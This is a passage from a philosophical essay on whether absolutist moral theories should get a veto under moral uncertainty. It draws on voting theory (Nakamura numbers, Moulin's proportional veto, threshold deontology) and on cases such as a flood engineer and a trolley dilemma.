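| A, B and C | 40% each | 13.3% each |
| D | 30% | 30% |

Plain addition favours D, whereas spreading the opposition favours the other three. Spreading would therefore lead the agent to do something with a 40% chance of being absolutely wrong when an option with a 30% chance was available. Forbidding more does not make a theory less likely to be true, so plain addition seems better for moral uncertainty. Halpern and colleagues accept that rewarding flexible voters is sometimes inappropriate. If one party runs twenty candidates and another runs two, a voter who approves of all the first party's candidates is not especially open-minded.

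### How large a majority may overturn a choice?

Economists reached similar fractions when they asked how large a majority must be for its decisions to be stable. Suppose society keeps an option unless a large enough majority prefers a particular alternative. If the required majority is too small, every option may lose to another.

Kenjiro Nakamura's 1979 theorem, which *Preference aggregation theory without acyclicity* (2011) extends, shows that an undefeated option is guaranteed exactly when the number of options is smaller than the Nakamura number, provided that nobody's preferences form a cycle. The Nakamura number is the size of the smallest collection of winning groups that have no member in common. If a winning group needs a share q of the voters, it can leave out up to a share 1 − q. It therefore takes at least 1/(1 − q) winning groups for every voter to be left out of at least one,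 so an undefeated option is guaranteed among n options if q is above (n − 1)/n. With four options, the required majority must exceed 75%.

Exactly 75% isn't enough, as an example with four voters shows. They rank the options ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, from best to worst. Three of the four prefer A to B, three prefer B to C, three prefer C to D, and three prefer D to A.

In *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, Greenberg (1979) studied the same problem for a continuous range of options, such as the ways of dividing a budget. If the options vary along d dimensions and people's preferences are suitably well behaved, the required majority must exceed d/(d + 1).

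These majorities are far larger than the 25% that was enough in the flood because voters in these models can object to any option that is not their favourite. If each theory objects to n − 1 of n options, the formula m/n also gives (n − 1)/n. A veto can safely have a lower cutoff because a constraint theory may block only what it absolutely forbids, and most constraint theories forbid few of the available options.

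### The proportional veto

Instead of setting a cutoff, an agent could ration the number of options each theory may strike out. The French economist Hervé Moulin proposed such a scheme for voters in 1981. A group with a share p of the votes may strike out p × n of the n options, rounded up, minus one. *Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) illustrates the problem this scheme addresses with a hundred people who must choose among a, b and c. Sixty rank them abc and forty rank them bca. A majority vote selects a, the worst option for forty people. Under Moulin's rule, the forty may strike out one option, since 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, which rounds up to 2, and subtracting one leaves 1. They strike out a, and the sixty, who may also strike out one, choose c, which leaves b.

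Voters who agree may pool their shares. A group can block an option if its members all prefer certain other options and together have enough vetoes to strike out everything else. The options that no group can block form the proportional veto core.

In the flood there are four options, so credence takes the place of votes as follows.

| Theory or group | Credence | Credence × 4 | Options it may strike out |
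|---|---|---|---|
| No Killing | 30% | 1.2 | 1 |
| Duty to Rescue | 20% | 0.8 | 0 |
| No Coercion | 15% | 0.6 | 0 |
| No Lying | 10% | 0.4 | 0 |
| Duty to Rescue and the welfare theory together | 45% | 1.8 | 1 |

No Killing vetoes opening the gate on the farmer. Duty to Rescue and the welfare theory together veto doing nothing, because both rank it last. The engineer may still lie or use force, and the theories can bargain over which.

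Moulin proved that the core is never empty. One way to see this is to imagine that the theories pay to remove options:

1. Each option costs 1 to remove, so removing all n would cost n. Each theory gets a budget just under its credence times n.
2. Each theory pays towards removing its worst option until that option is fully paid for, then moves on to the next worst. The budgets add up to less than n, so at least one option, x, is never fully paid for.
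3. Suppose a group with combined credence P could block x. Its members would all prefer some set of options to x, and the number of options outside that set would be less than P × n.
4. No member has paid anything towards removing the preferred options, because it would have had to finish paying for x first. The whole group's budget therefore went on the options outside the set. If the budgets are close enough to their limit, that is enough to remove all of those options, including x. But x was never fully paid for, so no group can block it.

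Avoiding deadlock leaves absolutists with less protection. A theory with 30% credence that forbids six options out of ten may strike out only two of them, because its share of the ten options is three and the scheme subtracts one. It would have to choose which two, and the other four would remain available unless other theories struck them out. A theory acting alone can strike out nothing unless its credence is above 1/n, where n is the number of options. With two options, that means more than 50%, so 10% credence in the theory that forbids pushing George in front of the trolley would give him no protection.

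### Near-copies

Since the number of vetoes depends on the number of options, an agent can change which theories can block which options by describing the same choice differently. George's case has two options, to push him or leave him alone. Suppose the agent instead lists ten ways of leaving him alone, such as standing still, sitting down and walking away. There are now eleven options, and 0.1 × 11 = 1.1, so the theory with 10% credence gets one veto. It vetoes the push, so the agent must leave George alone.

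The same trick is disastrous in the flood. If the engineer lists eight ways of doing nothing instead of one, there are again eleven options. No Lying can now strike out the lie, No Coercion can strike out force, and No Killing can strike out opening the gate. Duty to Rescue and the welfare theory together can strike out only four of the eight ways of doing nothing, so the engineer does nothing and the town drowns. The theories that rank the lie above doing nothing have 90% of the credence between them, but even together they can strike out only nine options, and they would need to strike out ten to guarantee the lie.

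A summed cutoff doesn't have this problem, because the credence against the lie is 10% however many ways of doing nothing the engineer lists. *Where Should Society Draw the Line* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies rules for deciding which options a society should accept. It proves that fixed cutoffs are essentially the only rules that judge each option independently of the others, treat all voters alike, treat identical options alike, and never reject an option because it gained approval.

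Weighting the options is one way to repair the proportional veto. *Generalized Veto Core and a Practical Voting Rule with Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) allows unequal weights on both voters and candidates. An agent could use credences as the weights on theories, and have near-copies share the weight of a single option. If the eight ways of doing nothing share a quarter of the total weight, the engineer may again lie or use force. But someone must decide which options count as copies. Opening the gate fully and opening it halfway may be the same act on one theory but not on another.

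Chooi, Gölz and colleagues regard this sensitivity as useful in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026). They consider groups that choose a joint statement from the practically unlimited number a language model could write. Suppose the model produces a neutral summary 99% of the time and an insult to a minority 1% of the time. Even a small minority can then block the insult, because insults make up so little of the range. They add that this is fair only if the range of options is broadly acceptable to the voters. The sensitivity is harder to defend for moral choices. The only way to save everyone in an emergency may be a rare and ingenious one, and its rarity does not justify letting a theory with little credence block it.

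### Measuring options by volume

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) measures vetoes by volume instead of by number of options. It combines several people's goals into one policy for an AI system, where a policy can mix actions with different probabilities. The possible policies form a solid shape in a space of many dimensions, and a group with 30% of the people may veto about 30% of the shape's volume. Each person in turn cuts off the part that is worst for them. The paper shows that some policy always survives if each person's veto is very slightly smaller than their full share.

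We can apply this to all the lotteries over the engineer's four options, assuming that each prohibition ranks lotteries first by the chance of a violation. The share of lotteries that give a particular option a chance above t is (1 − t)³. No Lying may rule out the 10% of lotteries most likely to end in a lie. Setting (1 − t)³ to 0.1 gives t ≈ 0.54, so on its own it can rule out only lotteries with more than about a 54% chance of lying. No Killing may rule out 30% of lotteries, so it can rule out those with more than about a 33% chance of drowning the farmer.

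Measured this way, a veto limits the probability of a violation. A theory would need 100% credence to lower that limit to zero. The volumes also depend on which options the agent mixes, so adding more ways of doing nothing still changes them.

### Combining the two kinds of rule

Fixed cutoffs and proportional vetoes fail in different ways. Dong and colleagues tested both on five datasets, including a survey in which 301 people gave their priorities for allocating donor kidneys. The version of the proportional veto they used, in which nobody may help to block an option they approve of, accepted at least one option that fewer than half the people approved of in all 60 kidney cases. The least popular accepted option typically had only 8% approval. In 37 of the 60 cases, a simple majority cutoff accepted an option that a minority was entitled to block under the proportional rule.

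If credences behaved like these votes, a proportional veto could fail to block an act that the agent was 92% sure was wrong. The paper's compromise requires every accepted option to have at least 50% approval, and gives larger minorities more power. When everyone else approves of the disputed options, a group with a share s of the votes can block a share s/(1 − s) of those options. A group with 10% of the votes can block about 11% of the options, and one with 40% can block about 67%.

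However, the paper also reports Moulin's result that a group making up a share s of the population can veto at most a share s of the options if at least one option must always remain. The compromise exceeds this limit. That is acceptable for a society deciding what to permit, because it may permit nothing on the list, but the engineer has to choose one of the options.

Agents who bargain over whole packages face a related problem, since one package may contain several acts that a theory forbids. Aziz, Guo and Lederer (2026), in *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences*, extend Moulin's rule to elections with several winners, such as a university department choosing ten guidelines for supervising PhD students that will bind every member. They prove that some set of winners always respects every group's share of vetoes. But in one of their examples, with five candidates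 and two seats, a majority that dislikes two candidates can insist only that one of them stay out. If the two candidates were acts that a theory absolutely forbids, a package containing either would break the constraint.

### Vetoes that lapse when enough is at stake

A veto could instead depend on the stakes. Threshold deontology, also called moderate deontology, holds that one may break a constraint only to prevent something sufficiently bad. *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology* (Cook, 2017) quotes the philosopher Thomas Nagel's suggestion that one may kill an innocent person only when nothing else would prevent a very great evil, such as fifty deaths. Michael Moore compares the threshold to the top of a dam. Rising water has no effect until it reaches the top and spills over.

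The stakes at which a constraint gives way can vary with the constraint. Cook notes that most moderate deontologists would allow a lie to save a few lives, but not a murder. With fifty lives at stake, the vetoes on lying and perhaps on force would lapse. The veto on drowning the farmer would remain, because killing him is not the only way to save the town. The engineer could then save everyone, even if a veto required no minimum credence.

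In the harder version, the engineer can't reach the farmer, and exactly fifty people are in danger. If the constraint yields at fifty deaths, as in Nagel's wording, the engineer may open the gate. If it yields only at more than fifty, the engineer must let the town drown.

The legal philosopher Larry Alexander objects that any such line is arbitrary. If preventing fifty deaths is enough to justify killing someone, it is hard to explain why preventing forty-nine is not. He also points out that a threshold can have perverse results just below the line. Suppose the threshold is fifty and forty-nine people are in danger. An agent could endanger one more person to reach the threshold, then kill one innocent person to save all fifty. The result is no better than killing one to save the forty-nine, which the theory forbids. A defender could refuse to count anyone the agent endangered in order to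 reach the threshold. That would block the manoeuvre but not explain why the line is at fifty.

One reply to the charge of arbitrariness is that many useful concepts have blurred edges. Heaps of sand exist, for example, even though nobody can say how many grains make one. This supports the view that some number of deaths is enough for a veto to lapse, but an agent still needs an answer in the borderline cases. Cook proposes locating thresholds by a democratic appeal to ordinary moral intuitions. That would at least give the agent a figure that no single person had invented. It is less convincing as a justification, because absolutists believe that an innocent person's rights don't depend on how many people would approve of violating them.

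Another objection is that a theory with thresholds is no longer deontological. Saul Smilansky argues that someone who lets consequences override constraints holds a mixture of two views. Cook replies that the mixture is mostly deontological. On Nagel's figure, a killing weighs about as much as fifty deaths, so a moderate deontologist and an absolutist would agree on nearly every real decision.

For a veto, it matters whether the threshold is part of the theory or added by the agent. If it is part of the theory, the theory does not forbid the act beyond that point, so the agent overrides nothing by allowing it. But the theory then has no absolute constraint there to protect. If the theory is absolutist and the agent adds the threshold, the agent overrides the theory in exactly the cases where it differs from a moderate one.

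Even with a threshold, a theory with a credence of one in a million could still block every act it forbids below that threshold. The agent would therefore need a credence cutoff as well, and would have to defend two discontinuities.

Both jumps disappear if the threshold rises smoothly with credence. Suppose a moderate theory values lives as utilitarianism does, but adds a penalty of fifty extra lives for each killing. If the agent has credence p in this theory and the rest in utilitarianism, the average penalty is 50 × p lives.

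| Credence in the moderate theory | Net lives that must be exceeded to justify a killing |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50 |
| 30% | 15 |
| 10% | 5 |
| One in a million | 0.00005 |

A small change in credence now makes only a small difference, and a theory with one-in-a-million credence blocks almost nothing. But this again amounts to maximizing expected choiceworthiness with a finite penalty, and neither theory has a veto.

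## Why should constraint theories have a veto and others not?

Suppose an agent has 80% credence in utilitarianism, 10% in egoism and 10% in a theory that absolutely forbids pushing George in front of the trolley. If a constraint theory gets a veto when it has at least 10% credence, this one can block the push. Egoism has the same credence and utilitarianism has eight times as much, but neither can block anything. To justify this difference, a defender of the veto could appeal to the nature of absolute prohibitions, to caution, or to the protection of minorities.

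### Does a weight misrepresent a prohibition?

An agent who gives violations a finite weight in effect replaces the absolutist theory with a moderate one. Expected choiceworthiness also requires a common scale for all theories. In *Does MITE Make Right?*, Hedden accepts that each theory may fit some formal framework but doubts that one framework could fit them all. An agent could score violations at minus infinity, or adjust the scores in each decision so that a violation always comes last. These methods can give different recommendations, and Hedden finds it hard to see how anyone could justify choosing one over the other.

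A veto avoids the problem because the agent removes the forbidden options without scoring them. But other theories besides absolutist ones are also hard to score. Hedden discusses theories on which giving to charity is admirable but optional. On such a theory, you may give $1,000 online or keep it, and you may give $1,000 by post or keep it. But if you are going to give, you should give online, because the money arrives sooner. If two options score equally whenever you may choose either, then both ways of giving must score the same as keeping the money, and so the same as each other, even though giving online is better.

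If being hard to score entitled a theory to special power, this theory would be entitled to some too. Its equivalent of a veto would be a guarantee that the agent may keep the money, even if the agent has 90% credence in theories that require giving it away. A defender who wants vetoes only for constraint theories needs another reason to refuse that guarantee.

The argument also confuses two questions. An absolute prohibition on killing settles whether the good that killing would do could justify it, but not what to do if the prohibition may not exist. Similarly, a judge who doubts that parliament ever passed a statute cannot resolve the doubt by reading that the statute allows no exceptions. Utilitarianism is equally absolute, since it implies that nothing but welfare matters. An agent who decided on that basis would have to ignore the constraint theory completely.

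The agent can represent a constraint theory accurately without letting it win, so a defender can't justify the veto as merely ensuring accurate representation. In a moral parliament, ten of a hundred delegates can vote against pushing George however many people are on the track. They represent the prohibition accurately even if the other ninety outvote them.

### Rewarding a theory for its form

Suppose the agent has 10% credence in an absolutist theory and 30% in a theory that permits killing an innocent person only to save more than ten billion people who are already alive. Fewer people than that exist, so the two theories agree about every killing anyone could consider today. If only theories with absolute constraints get vetoes, the less credible theory can block the push but the more credible one cannot.

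A utilitarian could also exploit the veto rule. "Never do less good than you could" is a prohibition, and no amount of good could justify breaking it, because breaking it means doing less good. If it counted as an absolute constraint, utilitarianism could veto every option except the best. A defender of the rule can exclude it by requiring a constraint to identify forbidden acts without comparing their total results, as a ban on killing does. This requirement fits what philosophers usually mean by a constraint, but it does not make constraint theories more likely to be true. In Newberry and Ord's parliament, by contrast, a theory's power depends only on the agent's credence in it.

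### Playing it safe

An argument from caution does not depend on a theory's form. *Running Risks Morally* (Weatherson, 2014) illustrates the argument's appeal with two cases before rejecting it. Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and finds an unmarked bottle that probably contains sweetener but might contain arsenic, so she should leave it out of the cake. Martha is choosing between steak and tofu. She is almost sure that eating meat is permissible, and certain that eating tofu is. If the cases are alike, she should choose the tofu. *Applying Moral Caution in the Face of Disagreement* defends such reasoning about vegetarianism, abortion and charitable giving.

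The argument for a veto would be that abstaining from an act is usually permissible on every theory, while the act itself might be absolutely wrong. MacAskill (2019), in *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, quotes a strong version from Pope John Paul II, who held that the mere probability that a human person is involved justifies an absolute prohibition on killing an embryo. This amounts to a veto that requires no minimum credence.

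MacAskill thinks that arguments from a perfectly safe option will almost never work, because an agent should consider every kind of reason. If eating meat is not morally wrong, Martha's enjoyment is a reason to have the steak, and the tofu is the worse choice overall. She therefore has to weigh the lost enjoyment against the risk of wrongdoing. This loss is small, but a veto would prevent her from weighing even a large one.

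The argument also does not single out constraint theories. A utilitarian who counts animal welfare may condemn the steak too, so caution would favour blocking it on that theory's behalf as well. Caution also sometimes favours acting over abstaining. For example, giving money to charity is safer than keeping it, since few theories forbid giving it and some forbid keeping it.

George's case has no safe option, because utilitarianism forbids leaving him alone. Public policy often has no safe option either. Weatherson notes that a legislator who bans abortion or meat-eating also takes a serious moral risk, because the ban may restrict people's liberty without sufficient reason.

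### Acts and omissions

When every option might be wrong, a defender of the veto needs to show that wrongly acting is worse than wrongly failing to act. Barrett and Schmidt (2024) examine this question for governments in *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*. Some political philosophers hold that a government may enforce a law only if it can justify the law to every reasonable person, which in effect gives each of them a veto. If at least one reasonable person is always right about whether a law is justified, this rule prevents every moral false positive, Barrett and Schmidt's term for enforcing an unjustified law. They object that the rule increases moral false negatives, which are failures to enforce justified laws, and that it ignores how serious each mistake would be.

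The same objection applies to George's veto. If the agent has 10% credence in the constraint theory and 90% in utilitarianism, the veto removes a 10% chance of wrongly pushing him but creates a 90% chance of wrongly leaving him alone. For an agent who weighs the two mistakes against each other, the veto is worthwhile only if wrongly pushing him is more than nine times as bad as wrongly leaving him alone.

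Barrett and Schmidt find some support for treating the mistakes differently. Many moral theories imply that wrongful acts are worse than wrongful omissions. Others deny this, but no plausible theory implies the reverse, so an uncertain agent should lean towards not acting. Suppose an agent gives 40% credence to the view that killing someone is ten times as bad as letting someone die, and 60% to the view that they are equally bad. If letting someone die counts the same on both views, killing one person is on average as bad as letting 4.6 people die (0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1). The agent may then kill one person to save five, but not to save four. Barrett and Schmidt likewise conclude that public justification is a weighty principle that high stakes can override, which makes it much weaker than a veto.

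A utilitarian can also object to treating inaction as the default. To a utilitarian, standing by while two people die is a choice that results in two deaths, and calling it "doing nothing" does not make it more acceptable. Suppose a machine will drop George in front of the trolley unless the agent presses a button. Many constraint theories would not count leaving the button alone as killing him, so a veto on killing would not protect him. For a utilitarian, the choice is still between one death and two. A rule that protects George when the agent would have to kill him, but not when the agent need only leave the button alone, assumes the distinction between acts and omissions, which was one of the things the agent was unsure about.

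A defender might reply that ignoring the distinction also takes sides. But some ways of bargaining do not require the agent to decide which option counts as doing nothing. The random dictator and anti-utopia points depend only on how the theories score the options, so they are the same whether George dies because the agent pushes him or because the agent leaves the button alone, unless a theory scores the two deaths differently. If the constraint theory does so, the bargain will reflect that.

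### Vetoes for every theory

Giving every theory a veto over whatever it considers wrong would treat them equally, but it would leave very few options. In Kira's Dinner, Human Welfare permits only the pork pie and Vertebrate Welfare permits only the linguine, so these two theories alone would veto all three dishes. The same happens whenever two theories each permit only the best option and disagree about which one is best.

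A less drastic rule would let each theory veto only options that are disastrous by its own standards. Barrett and Schmidt give an example with two reasonable people, whom we can treat as two moral theories with equal credence.

| | First theory | Second theory |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise law | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| First theory's favourite law | Excellent | A disaster |
| Second theory's favourite law | A disaster | Excellent |
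| Passing nothing | A disaster | A disaster |

Letting each theory veto only disasters allows the compromise law to survive, whereas the theories could not agree on any law if each approved only its first choice. Having no law is not protected as the default, so the rule does not favour omissions.

It is difficult to decide what counts as a disaster. Kaczmarek and colleagues point out that absolutist deontology uses only permissions and prohibitions, while scalar utilitarianism only ranks outcomes as better or worse. The agent would have to invent a category of disasters for both. If a small lie is not a disaster, an absolute ban on lying loses its veto over small lies. And if a million people are on George's track, both pushing him and leaving him alone seem disastrous on one theory or the other, so no option is left. Equal vetoes work well when there is an acceptable compromise, but bargaining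 without vetoes can usually find that compromise too.

### Protecting minorities

A constraint theory with 10% credence would lose every majority vote. Newberry and Ord compare this to the tyranny of the majority in politics, but the imagined lottery in their parliament already gives every small party, including egoists and utilitarians, some influence.

A veto for constraint theories is poorly suited to protecting minorities. It gives extra power to a constraint theory with 60% credence, which already has a majority, and no protection to a utilitarian theory with 10%. A defender could say that the minority to protect is George, whom others would sacrifice for their own benefit. But whether George has a claim that outweighs the lives of others is the point in dispute between the theories. The agent's credence in the constraint theory already reflects how convincing that claim is, so using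 the claim to justify a veto would count it twice.

The comparison with political minorities also fails because a moral theory has no interests, so always losing can't harm it. A theory matters to the decision only because it may be true. Members of a political minority deserve equal concern whether or not their beliefs are true, and repeatedly outvoting them can harm them and even lead to violence.

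### A test for using a veto

Even where vetoes protect real communities, they can cause serious deadlock. *Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* describes how the largest unionist or nationalist party in Northern Ireland can bring down the Assembly by leaving the executive. The Assembly was suspended from 2002 to 2007, from 2017 to 2020, and from 2022 to early 2024. Misuse was also a problem. The Democratic Unionist Party brought two petitions of concern against changes to abortion law, even though its former leader said some Irish nationalists supported the party because of its position on abortion.

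Listing the permitted subjects in advance might prevent this, but the paper argues that communities' interests change and that constitutions are hard to amend. It proposes a test based on Rawls's idea of public reason. A community must defend its veto with reasons that anyone committed to using vetoes fairly should accept, such as freedom, equality or the rule of law. Having a vital interest at stake is necessary but not sufficient. A community that cannot pass the test must refrain from using its veto, and the legislature decides by majority vote as usual.

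The paper suggests human rights law as a practical standard. Suppose a bill would let local councils allocate social housing, and one community wants to veto it because councils have discriminated against its members. International law recognises a right to adequate housing but does not specify which level of government should allocate it. The veto would therefore fail, even though the councils might discriminate again.

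Part of this test would work for moral theories. Before using a veto, the agent could be required to name the constraint, identify the act that would break it, and explain why it would. No Pork could then veto the pork pie but not the linguine. A theory that forbids forced evictions could not veto a law merely because a council might later misuse it, unless the theory also forbids taking that risk. A list of permitted vetoes is more practical for moral theories than in politics because a theory's prohibitions, unlike a community's interests, do not change.

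The requirement to give shared reasons would not work as well. The constraint theory's delegates would have to defend George's veto on grounds that utilitarian delegates should also accept. They could mention the fear that would spread if people pushed strangers in front of trolleys. But if pushing George would do more good than harm even counting that fear, they would have no shared reason left. The requirement would then remove the veto in just the cases where the two theories disagree.

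Some public reason theorists allow people to reject a law for reasons that others do not share. *Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* considers this unsuitable for divided societies, where such reasons are often part of the conflict. Barrett and Schmidt think it suits moral uncertainty better, because a reasonable person's objection to a law has a significant chance of being correct, whether or not everyone shares the reason for it. If the same approach is applied to moral theories, a theory's veto depends only on whether the violation is real and on the agent's credence in the constraint.

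Someone must also judge whether a veto passes. The paper rules out the communities and prefers independent human rights commissions to courts, partly because Bosnian Serb parties have contested the rulings of Bosnia's Constitutional Court. An agent deliberating alone has no independent body to consult, and may interpret the prohibition too narrowly if they want to push George or too broadly if they are afraid to act.

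### Does moral uncertainty matter at all?

All these arguments assume that what an agent ought to do depends partly on credences in moral theories. Hedden distinguishes three senses of "ought". Suppose your friend has a headache and you have pills that look like painkillers but are rat poison. Objectively, you ought not to give them to your friend, but subjectively, given what you believe about the pills, you ought to. A veto rule needs a third sense, which would also take your moral uncertainty into account. Hedden tentatively suggests that this third sense has no important role in ethics. You may have no way of discovering what is in the pills, but if people can discover basic moral truths by reasoning, those truths are in principle available to everyone.

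Weatherson similarly denies that moral recklessness is wrong. Carla should leave out the syrup because it might kill someone, but Martha knows what she is eating, and her doubts do not make eating meat wrong if it is in fact permissible. Weatherson and Hedden also share a worry about motivation with the philosopher Michael Smith, from whom they take the idea that good people care directly about things like honesty, justice and their friends' welfare, and not only about doing whatever turns out to be right. On this view, a good person would spare George out of concern for him, without needing to calculate whether a theory with 10% credence had a veto.

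Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, argues from blame:

1. If moral credences determine what people ought to do, someone who is certain of a false moral view ought to follow it.
2. People are not to blame for doing what they ought to do, given their beliefs.
3. Someone who does wrong while certain of a false moral view would therefore be blameless.
4. But false moral views do not excuse wrongdoing, so moral credences do not determine what people ought to do.

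Harman acknowledges that the last step is controversial. If the argument succeeds, the question of vetoes does not arise. The agent must not push George if there is an absolute constraint against it, even if the agent has only 1% credence in that constraint, and if there is no such constraint, the agent's belief in one does not protect George. This would make rights independent of belief, which absolutists want and a veto cannot achieve, but it would give an uncertain agent no guidance.

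Two of Harman's cases are a problem for the veto even if moral uncertainty does matter. Bernard, an American slaveholder in the early 1800s, is 90% sure that he must beat slaves who disobey, and 10% sure that beating them is gravely wrong. Bob has promised to teach his daughter to drive, as he taught her twin brother. After listening to some conservative speeches, he is 10% sure that teaching a woman to drive is gravely wrong. Harman thinks that Bernard should not beat anyone and that Bob should keep his promise. But if both prohibitions were absolute, a veto with a 10% cutoff would stop both the beatings and the driving lessons, and no other cutoff could separate the two cases because the credences are equal.

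*How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting* replies to Harman that a theory of moral uncertainty can avoid such counterintuitive results. For example, it could count only rational credences, a possibility Barrett and Schmidt discuss. Bernard's doubts about slavery would then count, but Bob's new doubts about women drivers might not. This helps less in George's case, because philosophers who have thought carefully about whether to push him still disagree.
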